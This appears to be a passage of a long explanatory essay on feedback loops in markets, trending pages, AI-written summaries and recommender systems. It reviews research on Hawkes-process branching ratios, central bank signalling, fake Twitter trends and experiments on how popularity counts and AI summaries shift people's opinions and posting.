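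The theory's main weakness is that it is very hard to test. Soros accepted that the feedback can reinforce a trend, correct it or be negligible for long periods. Reflexivity is therefore compatible with a price that soars, falls back or barely moves. To rule anything out, the theory would need a measure of how strong the feedback is in a given market at a given time, and Soros didn't offer one. He thought theories about events with thinking participants could not meet the standards of natural science anyway.

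However, feedback alone does not make prediction impossible, as Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, showed in 1954. Simon considered an election poll. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each point by which a published poll exceeds 50 percent attracts another 0.3 points of support. If a pollster publishes 52, the candidate gets 52.6, but a forecast of 52.9 will be right. Grunberg and Modigliani made the same argument for prices. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more and the price falls, but some forecast in between leads to exactly the harvest that makes it true. When many forecasts affect each other, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an accurate set of forecasts exists if the outcomes stay within limits and respond continuously to the forecasts.

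If the response to a forecast jumps instead of changing continuously, there may be no correct forecast, just as a trending label that reduces activity may never settle on or off. The pollster also has to know how voters will respond, and Soros's theory is hard to test because that same number is missing. The correct poll of 52.9, like the correct traffic forecast in the rain, does not show what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

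### A family tree of events

A *Hawkes process* attaches a number to reflexivity. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists adopted it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Some events come from outside, and every event, whatever its origin, raises the chance of further events for a while. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

rate(*t*) = μ + the sum of φ(*t* − *tᵢ*) over all past events

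where μ is the rate of outside events, *tᵢ* is the time of a past event, and φ describes how much an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under φ is the *branching ratio*, *n*, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

Suppose *n* is 0.7 and 100 pieces of news each cause one trade. These trades trigger 70 more, which trigger 49, then about 34, and so on, for a total of about 333 trades. In general, one outside event leads to an average of 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*) events, including itself, a formula that also appears in *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the exchange operator CME. Earlier trades caused 233 of the 333 trades, or 70 percent. This share equals *n* because each outside event triggers an average of *n*/(1 − *n*) others, and dividing that by the total of 1/(1 − *n*) gives *n*.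 This holds as long as *n* is below 1 and the rate of outside events is steady.

The undamped summary loop follows the same arithmetic. With a stable signal of 100 posts and a gain of 0.7, the first summary adds 70 posts, the next adds another 49, and activity settles at 333. The gain *g* corresponds to *n*, and each equals the share of activity that the system itself causes.

On a real platform the two numbers would differ, because people also reply to each other without any summary. Suppose each post directly triggers 0.5 further posts through ordinary conversation and 0.2 through the summary. A Hawkes model fitted to the posts would give *n* = 0.7, and 100 outside posts would lead to 333 in all, compared with 200 without the summary. The stable signal is therefore 200, and the summary is responsible for the other 133, or 40 percent of the total. The gain is 0.4 rather than 0.2 because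 each post that the summary attracts also attracts replies. A lively platform with no summaries could also have an *n* of 0.7, but its gain would be zero.

Hawkes processes can also include several kinds of events that trigger one another, as the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015) describes. That version would suit topics that draw attention to each other, like the bridge and the mayor.

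### How reflexive is the stock market?

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) was the first paper to estimate *n* as a measure of reflexivity. Filimonov and Sornette studied E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. They counted every change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, as an event. Their data contained about 24 million events in regular trading hours between 1998 and August 2010. Because the pace of trading varies over the day, they fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, in which they could treat the outside rate as constant.

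The branching ratio was about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On these figures, more than 70 percent of price changes since 2007 were reactions to earlier price changes. Filimonov and Sornette linked the increase to automated trading. More trading alone did not explain it, because the high values disappeared when they randomized the timing of events but kept the same number per day.

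They also compared two days in 2010. On April 27, a credit-rating agency downgraded Greece and Portugal, and US shares fell sharply. On May 6, the day of the "flash crash," a large order set off a cascade of automated trades. Prices fell by similar amounts on both days, and volume rose to about five times the already high level of the preceding days. But *n* stayed in its normal range on April 27, while on May 6 it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It was already abnormal at 2:30 p.m., 15 minutes before the peak, when the pace of trading still looked much as it had on April 27. Two days are a small test, but if the result generalizes, it would help platforms, which have the same difficulty telling a reaction to news from a cascade when they count trends.

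A fund that splits one large order into many small ones creates a series of related events, and so do traders who react sensibly to each other's information. A high *n* therefore also doesn't mean that 70 percent of price changes are mistakes.

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same futures but found that *n* fluctuated around 1 from 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend. At that level the market is *critical*, or on the border of runaway growth, and almost no price change has an outside cause.

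The disagreement is about how long an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that it fades exponentially, on a single timescale, and looked at no more than 30 minutes at a time. Hardiman and colleagues assumed a power law, in which influence drops quickly at first but then fades very slowly, and fitted two months at a time. Their longer fit includes reactions that come hours or days later, which the 30-minute method misses, in *n*. To check that this could explain the earlier result, they simulated markets in which *n* was always exactly 1 but the fastest reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the 30-minute method to these simulations, it gave an *n* below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published curve. They argued that reflexivity had become faster but had not increased in amount. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*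 (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) again supported *n* = 1 with a simpler method.

Filimonov and Sornette replied with a simulation in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They generated random events, with no triggering, and let the outside rate change from time to time. The fitted *n* came out near 1, although the true value was 0. This happens because when a busy afternoon follows a quiet morning, the afternoon's events are close together, and in a model with a constant outside rate, only triggering can account for the crowding. Unusually long gaps and inaccurate timestamps can also raise the fitted *n*. Filimonov and Sornette stood by their own values of 0.7 to 0.8.

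So each side has shown, using data with a known *n*, that the other's method can produce the other's result even when that result is wrong. This makes it hard to trust either estimate very far.

Later work has mostly added reasons for caution. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, found that many fits that look good by eye fail formal tests. For euro-dollar trades, they got acceptable fits over an hour or a day, but not over longer periods. The better fits had *n* around 0.8. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, argued against *n* = 1 and attributed earlier estimates near that value to trends, shocks and shifts in the data that had not been properly accounted for.

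Three papers from autumn 2026 suggest that the question is still open:

- The data feed can create events. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US stocks, most of which nearly always had a gap of one cent between the best offers to buy and sell. In such stocks, about half of the recorded changes in the best offers were artifacts. Updates from different exchanges reached the central feed at slightly different times, so one price move could appear as two within a millisecond. Uncleaned data gave about three times as much triggering within one second as cleaned data.
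- A short runaway can look like a permanent near-runaway. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a process with *n* = 0.65 that jumped to 1.35 for a while and then returned. A standard fit with one constant *n* typically gave 0.96, though the average over time was only 0.79.
- More data may not help near the limit. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, offers a rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of events by (1 − *n*)². A million events and a fitted *n* of 0.999 give a result of 1, far too little to pin down the distance from 1. If the true value were 0.998, the average family would have 500 members instead of 1,000.

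Researchers still publish new estimates of *n*. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates *n* at 0.75 for changes in the price of bitcoin, and *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates it at close to 1 for short-term electricity trading, in both calm and stressed periods. These values are plausible, but studies that use the same method can share its biases.

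A platform that fitted a Hawkes model to its post counts would have all of these problems. News changes the outside rate constantly. Automated accounts that post copied text create bursts much like the artifacts in Lee's data. Posts on a topic can multiply for an hour and then die down. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), a study of people's typed comments rather than trades, likewise concludes that the outside rate must be free to vary. Even a perfect fit would not separate the effect of the summary from that of ordinary replies. A fitted *n* might serve as an alarm, as on the day of the flash crash, but it would be poor evidence of how many posts a summary had caused.

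### The shape of a burst

The way attention rises and falls is another clue. In *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, Crane and Sornette (2008) tracked daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90 percent had little activity or fluctuated at random. The other 500,000 or so had bursts, which they explained with a Hawkes process in which people wait varying lengths of time before watching a video they have heard about.

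The paper's introductory example comes from web searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 and then declined. Searches for a Harry Potter film built up before its release and declined almost symmetrically afterward. The first pattern suggests an outside shock, and the second suggests word of mouth.

For the videos, Crane and Sornette sorted the bursts by the share of all views that came on the busiest day and measured how quickly views declined. If views fall in proportion to 1/*tᵖ*, where *t* is the number of days since the peak, a larger *p* means a faster decline. The last column of the table follows from the typical value of *p*.

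| Type of burst | Before the peak | Share of views on the peak day | Typical *p* | Daily views on day 10 relative to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | Hardly any growth | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | Hardly any growth | 20–80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Self-generated, much sharing | Gradual growth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

The model predicts all three values of *p* from one constant, which describes how long people wait before they act. That is fairly impressive, although sorting videos by the peak day's share already tends to separate them by rate of decline. Growth before the peak is a better test. When Crane and Sornette grouped videos by how fast they declined after the peak, the ones that declined slowly had also grown much more before it, as the model predicts.

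The method works less well when the platform reacts to activity. Crane and Sornette treat a video that YouTube features as one that receives an outside shock, which is reasonable if an editor picks it for independent reasons. But a trends page picks topics because they are already active. When the trending label appears on the topic that draws 70 posts an hour without it and 112 with it, the curve jumps as if something had happened in the world, but the cause is the platform's response to earlier posts. A gradual rise can also mislead, because it can look like people influencing each other when they are each responding to an outside fact, such as the release date of a Harry Potter film. The shape of a burst shows whether attention came suddenly or gradually, but only sometimes shows who or what caused it.

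### The central bank and the mirror

Besides growing too large, a signal can keep its normal size and lose its information. Economists know this problem from central banks, which study markets and private forecasts when setting short-term interest rates to control inflation.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed why a central bank can't simply raise rates whenever private forecasters expect inflation above its target. Suppose the target is 2 percent, inflation is heading for 3 percent, and the forecasters know it. They also expect the bank to react to their forecasts and bring inflation down to 2 percent, so they forecast 2 percent. The bank then sees no reason to act, and inflation goes to 3 percent. If the forecasters expect that failure and forecast 3 percent, the bank acts and makes them wrong again. When the bank follows the forecasts strictly,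 there is typically no outcome in which everyone's expectations are correct. Looser rules based on forecasts can allow too many possible outcomes. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may be useful but that a bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

Official attention can also change how people react to a number. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, describe how markets reacted to weekly money supply figures after the US Federal Reserve began to emphasize money growth in October 1979. The Fed had already published these figures for years. In the hour and a half around each announcement, the variance of movements in a key short-term interest rate was more than 30 times as large in the three years after the change as in the two years before. Interest rates were generally more volatile after the change, so attention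 probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

Morris and Shin's main argument is that the better a central bank guides expectations, the less it can learn from prices. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the true state of the economy, with weight 1 − *r*, and in line with what everyone else does, with weight *r*. A firm that sets a price, for instance, cares about its costs and also about its competitors' prices. Everyone has a private clue about the economy, with precision β, and hears the same public announcement, with precision α. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) People then give their private clue a weight of

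β(1 − *r*) / (α + β(1 − *r*))

and give the announcement the rest. If the two are equally precise and people do not care what others do, each gets half the weight. With *r* at 0.85, a value Morris and Shin take from work on how firms set prices, the private clue gets only 13 percent. The announcement is no more accurate than before, but it is a much better guide to what other people will do, because everyone has heard it.

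The bank learns about the economy by watching the average of what people do. If people had only their private clues, their errors would cancel out and the average would follow the economy closely. When they also hear the bank's estimate, that estimate makes up much of the average. The bank can subtract it, but still learns less than before, because only 13 percent of a change in the economy now shows up in the average, while the error in the bank's measurement of the average is unchanged. The precision of what the bank learns falls with the square of that share, to about 1/59 of its former value. Even if people do not care what others do, it falls to a quarter. The problem gets worse as the bank gets better at forecasting, because people then rely on it more.

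*Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) starts from the economist Paul Samuelson's joke comparing a central bank that reacts to markets to a monkey reacting to its own reflection in a mirror. In the paper's model, the bank sets policy based partly on a market signal and partly on its own survey data, while traders try to guess what it will do. In one worked case, traders give their private information a weight of two-thirds if the bank ignores the market, and 0.42 if the bank gives the market a weight of 0.63. If the bank follows the market alone, traders ignore their private information completely, and the market signal reflects only the prevailing story.

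In this example, ignoring the market and following it completely both give an expected squared error of 1, while the best weight, 0.63, gives 0.27. The bank has to commit to that weight in advance, because once traders have acted on their own information, the bank is tempted to rely on them more. If traders foresee this, the weight ends up at 0.71 and the market is less informative.

The 2018 model includes an assumption that matters a great deal for platforms, which is that the bank cannot adjust for the prevailing story. Morris and Shin show that if it could, it could remove almost all of the error by giving the story a negative weight. A platform knows what its summary said, but it would also have to know how much people relied on the summary. It would also need a measure of activity with little noise, since subtraction fails in the 2005 model because of noise.

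### Svensson's objection

In 2002 Morris and Shin had made a related but stronger claim, that more precise public information can leave society worse off. They assumed that matching other people has no social value, so people who rely too heavily on an announcement harm everyone. The economist Lars Svensson objected that this happens only under very unusual conditions. By the formula in Morris and Shin's 2005 paper, a small improvement in public information does harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise. And if public information is at least as precise as private information, having it is always better than having none. The Federal Reserve's forecasts tend to be more accurate than private ones, so the harmful case looked unlikely.

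Morris and Shin replied that professional forecasters are the wrong comparison because the people in the model are firms and households. A shopkeeper may know very little about the national economy but a lot about the shop's own costs. In a further reply with Hui Tong, they gave an example in which people's errors are correlated and public information does harm even when it is very precise. They also argued that the precision of public information is not independent of the precision of private information, because the bank learns much of what it knows by watching private decisions. Morris and Shin accept a different objection from Michael Woodford, that more precise public information cannot do harm in the model if coordination is useful in itself.

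Svensson seems to be right that the 2002 result needs special conditions. But his objection concerns welfare, and in the 2005 model an announcement always makes the average action less informative, whether or not people are better off overall. Morris and Shin write that the size of this loss in practice is difficult to test with data, and that their argument is therefore "conjectural and speculative" at best. They mention poor central bank forecasts as a possible symptom, but a forecast of trouble may also prove wrong because the bank acted on it and prevented the trouble.

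A trend summary resembles the announcement, and posts resemble the actions that the bank observes. Suppose a resident near the closed bridge notices that the detour floods when it rains. If the summary is about the mayor, the resident may write about the mayor because that is what people are discussing. The number of posts does not change, so the gain is zero, but the next summary has less information to draw on. A platform could therefore have a stable loop and still learn less and less from its users. However, nobody has measured how strongly people who post want to match each other, and some post to say something that nobody else has said.

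### Traders can bet against a mistake

Markets have a source of correction that platforms mostly lack. Traders who think a price is too high can sell, and they make money if they are right. In 1992, George Soros's fund bet that Britain could not maintain the pound's exchange rate, and made about $1 billion when the government gave up. Traders who are wrong lose money, so they eventually have less to trade with. Many contracts also end in a payment that depends on a fact. An inflation swap, for example, pays according to actual inflation, whatever traders expected.

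This correction is far from perfect. A bet against a bubble can lose a fortune before the bubble bursts, and the conglomerate boom lasted for years. But people who post about a false trend usually lose nothing, and people who recognize the mistake have no way to profit from it. A trend also has no settlement date on which someone compares it with the facts. Amazon's review highlights at least draw only on verified purchases, but those buyers don't stake any money on their reviews being right.

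Disagreement also affects prices and trend counts differently. Selling lowers a price and buying raises it, so traders who disagree partly cancel each other out, whereas posts that disagree all add to the count. If 500 people write that Iran has attacked Tel Aviv and 500 others write that it has not, a counter that looks for the phrase finds 1,000 posts. Unless the ranking treats denials differently, people who correct a false headline help keep it at the top of the page.

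## How strongly do trending labels and AI summaries move people?

A topic usually gets a trending label because of some news, so a rise in posts afterward could come from the label or the news. Fake trends avoid this problem because there is no news behind them. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) used two sets of fake trends from 2019 to estimate how many posts Twitter's trends page caused by itself.

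### Fake hashtags in Turkey and India

The Turkish set contains 418 hashtags, many of which advertised gambling sites or made political appeals. Attackers who controlled tens of thousands of hijacked accounts used them to tweet a hashtag at the same time, along with random Turkish words, and deleted the tweets within seconds. Twitter's software still counted the deleted tweets and listed the hashtag as trending, so users who clicked on it found hardly any tweets.

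The Indian set contains 75 hashtags from the 2019 general election. Organizers for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sent volunteers lists of prewritten tweets through WhatsApp, and the volunteers posted them at an agreed time. The researchers had the lists, so they could remove the coordinated tweets and count the rest.

The researchers also had to separate the effect of the trends page from word of mouth. They attributed a tweet to word of mouth if the user followed an account that had already used the hashtag, and to the trends page otherwise. By this method, trending raised the number of new tweets within five minutes by between 60 percent, in India, and 130 percent, in Turkey.

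In absolute terms, the increase was only about one tweet a minute, because few people had been using the hashtags before. It also faded quickly. Even if it had lasted an hour, the 60 extra tweets would be about 1 percent of the 5,268 that the median Indian hashtag collected. The earlier example of a self-sustaining trending label assumed a boost of 60 percent, at the low end of the measured range, but it also assumed that the boost lasts.

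The true effect could be larger. One BJP account had 17.4 million followers in 2022, and as soon as such an account used a hashtag, the method credited the network with all of its followers' later tweets, even if they had missed the original and found the hashtag on the trends page. Only 2.5 percent of the Indian users counted as reached through the page. Another 16 percent or so tweeted after exactly one account they followed had used the hashtag, and some of them may really have come from the page. Schlessinger and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low but still expect the true effect to be modest. (One of them, Dean Eckles, was a paid consultant to Twitter while they revised the paper.)

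People who came through the trends page were less active and had fewer followers than people who found the hashtag through the network. But in the Indian data they exposed about 40 percent of their followers to it, compared with 20 percent for the others. A trending label can therefore spread a topic to groups that had not heard of it, and counting only the first few minutes leaves out what happens in those groups later.

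These measurements come from a version of the page that no longer exists. In 2019 everyone in a region saw the same list of keywords, but X now personalizes many trends and has Grok write about some of them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on X since.

### Songs and votes

The best-known experiment on how visible popularity affects people's choices is the Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds," where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

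The eight charts differed more than they would have if the counts had only reflected taste. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro finished first in one world and 40th in another, and it ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

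Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2012 and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If trends work the same way, a prominent headline can get people to click, but whether they post will depend mostly on the story.

In a study published in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted a song chart so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real as new visitors followed it, but the very best songs recovered over time. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs in total when the chart was inverted, so promoting the wrong items can reduce activity on a platform.

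In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a similar experiment on a live social news site. They gave some of about 101,000 new comments a single fake upvote, gave others a single fake downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely than usual to upvote it, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users offset it with upvotes. The size of the effect varied with the subject of the news, so feedback gain may differ between topics on the same platform.

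### How often does the crowd correct itself?

Arnout van de Rijt argued in 2019 that people had drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from such experiments. He reanalyzed studies in which an inferior option had started with a large lead, and found that in every one the lead was shrinking and the better option was on course to overtake. On this view, social influence usually delays the right result rather than preventing it. However, the experiments often ended before the better option could overtake, so in those cases he was extrapolating.

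*Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves the same idea for star ratings. In its model, each new rating mixes the displayed ratings with the reviewer's own opinion. If the weight of the displayed ratings always stays below some limit smaller than 1, the average converges to what people really think, even if someone has added a finite number of fake ratings.

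Recovering from a bad start can take a very long time. With a plain average and no herding, the error from a bad start halves each time the number of ratings doubles. If the displayed ratings get a weight of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many ratings, and at a weight of 0.8, it takes about 32 times as many. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to real ratings, they found stronger herding on TripAdvisor than on Amazon.

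In the simple summary loop, the effect of the starting point also fades when the gain is below 1. But an error like the one in ranking topics A and B remains, because it came from their different gains.

Self-correction also depends on people being able to recognize quality. Anyone can tell that a song is bad by playing it, but most people who read that missiles have hit Tel Aviv cannot check whether it is true. The story may be over before the people who can check have changed the count.

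### What AI summaries do to opinions

Experiments on AI summaries mostly measure what people think after reading one. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasized either benefits or harms.

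Attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. Summaries at the top moved attitudes more than those in the middle, although only the difference for summaries about harms was statistically significant on its own. Intentions and policy support moved less than attitudes overall, and placement had no detectable effect on them. Summaries about harms shifted intentions by 0.21 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits shifted them by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The result for intentions matters more for a summary loop than the result for attitudes, because a platform counts only what people do.

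In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied Amazon's review summaries with 278 participants, who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers reversed the judgments in real summaries and kept the rest the same, so "easy to set up" could become "hard to set up".

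On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points toward the summary on a five-point scale, but in about half of the cases the rating did not change at all. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when people read them before the reviews. For someone with an average prior rating, the estimates imply the following shifts in attitude:

| | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
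| Summary before reviews | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Summary after reviews | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries may have had a larger effect than positive ones partly because of the scale, since people who already like a product after reading its description can move much further down than up. The reversed summaries were also more one-sided than most real ones.

When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved more toward the reviews. They also ranked the reviews as more helpful. But in about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved them more. The reverse happened in only about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, since something can change a person's mind without being helpful. Still, a platform that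 asked its users whether the summaries affected them would probably underestimate the effect.

The format of a summary can change the direction of its effect. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 people read simulated discussion threads with one of two AI aids. People conformed more to the majority when they saw what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed than when they read the comments alone. With a written summary of the discussion, they thought polarized threads were more balanced than they were, and changed their opinions less.

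A trends page can show both the number of people posting and a text describing what they think. The result may not carry over to such a page, because the threads were artificial, but if it does, the number would push people toward the majority and the text would hold them back from joining it. CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the paper, adds that neither aid significantly changed how willing people were to join the discussion.

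### More posts or fewer?

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether people write more or less after an AI summary appears. The most detailed one, *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), found that they write less. TripAdvisor began putting AI summaries of recent reviews at the top of some hotels' review pages in November 2023. The study compared TripAdvisor reviews of 619 of these hotels with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such summaries. A change in a hotel's service should affect reviews on both sites, so the difference between them should show the effect of the summary.

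Monthly reviews on TripAdvisor fell by 18 percent relative to Expedia. The drop was 22 percent where the summary drew on many reviews and 13 percent where it drew on few, which suggests that people saw less need to write when the summary already seemed complete. If some reviewers wrote on Expedia instead, the comparison exaggerates the drop.

The remaining reviews were about 4 percent shorter, slightly more positive, and closer to the summary in topic and tone. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. TripAdvisor builds its summaries from recent reviews, so the next summary would draw on fewer complaints, though Cheng and colleagues did not follow the summaries over time.

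Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found the opposite for women's sweaters on Amazon, where AI summaries increased the number of later reviews and left ratings unchanged, possibly because the summaries helped sell sweaters. More buyers would write more reviews even if no reviewer reacted to the summary.

The other two results also show opposite effects on participation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2026) studied Bilibili, a Chinese video site where viewers' comments scroll across the video as it plays. It found that AI summaries synchronized with the video increased the number of these comments. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media, in which summaries improved comment quality but reduced engagement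 with the threads.

The effect on content is more consistent. On TripAdvisor, on Bilibili and in the simulations, what people wrote after the summaries appeared was more alike or closer to the summary. So a summary can narrow what a platform learns from its users whether they post more or less, as when the resident writes about the mayor instead of the flooded detour.

### Weibo's cheerful summaries

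The study closest to a live summary loop uses data from Weibo, a Chinese social network that introduced AI summaries of trending hashtags in 2024. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) covers 2,421 summarized hashtags from November 2024. Software scored the tone of every text on a scale that typically runs from −2 to 2. The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the posts Weibo's model selected as sources, and 1.04 for the summaries.

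Readers do not seem to have picked up this cheerfulness, because later posts did not become more positive than posts on hashtags without summaries. Tone changed by 0.04 points less under positive summaries than in the comparison group, and by 0.01 points more under negative ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Given the standard errors, positive summaries could have raised the tone by about 0.04 points at most, which is small next to the average gap of 0.65 points between summaries and posts.

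But it is unclear how many people read the summaries. Users had to open a hashtag, scroll down to a folded box and tap it to see the full text on a new page. The feature was available only in the mobile app and for hashtags where enough users had requested it. The "after" period also began late, once a hashtag had made its last appearance on Weibo's list of hot searches, so some of the "before" posts may already have been reactions to a summary. The result is weak evidence about Grok's summaries, which X has placed at the top of a main feed. It also does not show whether people posted more, because the study tested only the tone of posts.

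### Why none of these numbers is the feedback gain

The feedback gain, *g*, is measured in extra posts per unit of prominence, but the opinion experiments don't count posts. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in attitudes could accompany a doubling of posts or no increase at all, since a summary may convince readers without leading them to post.

The Turkish and Indian hashtags come closer, but their gain depends on whether the fake tweets are counted in the starting total. Suppose a hashtag draws four genuine tweets in the five minutes before it trends and five more in the five minutes after, roughly in line with the reported increases. Dividing the five later tweets by the four earlier ones gives a gain of 1.25, enough for runaway growth. But Twitter's software also counted the fake tweets when selecting the hashtag for display. If there were 1,000 of them, the gain is about 0.005.

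Tweets using these hashtags had been increasing before the hashtags trended, but the growth then stopped or reversed. A self-sustaining loop would have kept them increasing, so this is also evidence against a gain above 1 for these hashtags. That is reassuring about unappealing topics such as gambling advertisements, but a story that people want to discuss could behave differently.

Estimating *g* requires varying prominence by degrees. Schlessinger and colleagues could do this only for 89 Turkish hashtags that entered the top 50 and the top 10 at different times. Reaching the top 10, which could put a hashtag on Twitter's home page, increased new tweets by an estimated 4 percent. The margin of error runs from a decrease of about 35 percent to an increase of almost 70 percent, so the estimate is of little use.

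The 18 percent drop in the TripAdvisor result shows the effect of switching a summary on. If the drop were the settled state of an undamped loop, it would correspond to a gain of about −0.22. It isn't really that state, because a loop would also require the summary's prominence to respond to the number of reviews, and the summary stays at the top of the page regardless of how many arrive.

The studies together suggest that a typical topic has a gain between about −0.2 and somewhere below 1, though this range is a reasonable guess rather than an estimate. It includes loops that slightly reduce activity and loops that multiply it several times. The range is a poor guide to the topics that matter most for runaway growth, because the effect of trending varied widely between hashtags and a page that selects for activity will tend to select the topics with the highest gains.

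## What do recommender-system studies show over many rounds?

The experiments on trending labels and AI summaries mostly measured the effect of a single exposure. Research on recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts each person sees, examines effects over dozens of rounds. Most of it relies on simulations, because outsiders can rarely experiment on a real platform for months.

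A typical recommender estimates each user's tastes from past clicks, displays items that seem to fit, and adds the new clicks to its training data. People can't click on items they never see, so the data contain little about anything the recommender left out. A summarizer like Grok, by contrast, can keep the same weights in every round. It does not need to estimate anyone's tastes, and it writes new text instead of picking from a catalog.

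Recommender systems and AI trend summaries both use data that mix what people wanted with what the platform showed them. A trends page most resembles the simplest recommender, which shows everyone the most popular items. Even though that recommender only counts, showing those items affects the next count.

### More alike, but no better served

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list. To be chosen over the first item on the list, the tenth had to appeal to the user about six times as much. Some recommenders trained only once, while others retrained at every step on all the data so far.

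Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so they used an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes as the benchmark.

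After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one pushed the overlap above the benchmark, and it kept rising without a matching gain in how much users liked their choices, an effect called *homogenization*. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become the most like their nearest neighbor.

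When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender homogenized them most. This result is the most relevant to trends, because a trends page that isn't personalized also shows everyone the same list. But the effect is probably weaker on a real page. The simulated recommender counted every choice since the beginning, so old favorites kept their lead, whereas a trend counter measures recent surges. The simulated users also had to choose something at every step, while real people can close the page.

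*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, reproduced the experiment and found even more homogenization with repeated training. But the result depends on the setup. In a simulation in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items made users more alike than one that learned from its own recommendations.

### An accurate recommender can narrow interests fastest

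The simulated users in that work had fixed tastes, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users whose interest in an item changes each time they see it. They call the process *degenerate* if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started. In a simple version, the next level of interest is (1 + *k*) times the current level, plus a constant *b*. This is the equation of the undamped summary loop, with 1 + *k* as the feedback gain and *b* as the stable signal, so the process is degenerate if 1 + *k* is above 1.

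Jiang and colleagues proved that if a recommender keeps showing an item forever, a user's interest in it degenerates under mild conditions. Roughly, interest must always have some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low. The recommender can then change only how fast interest degenerates.

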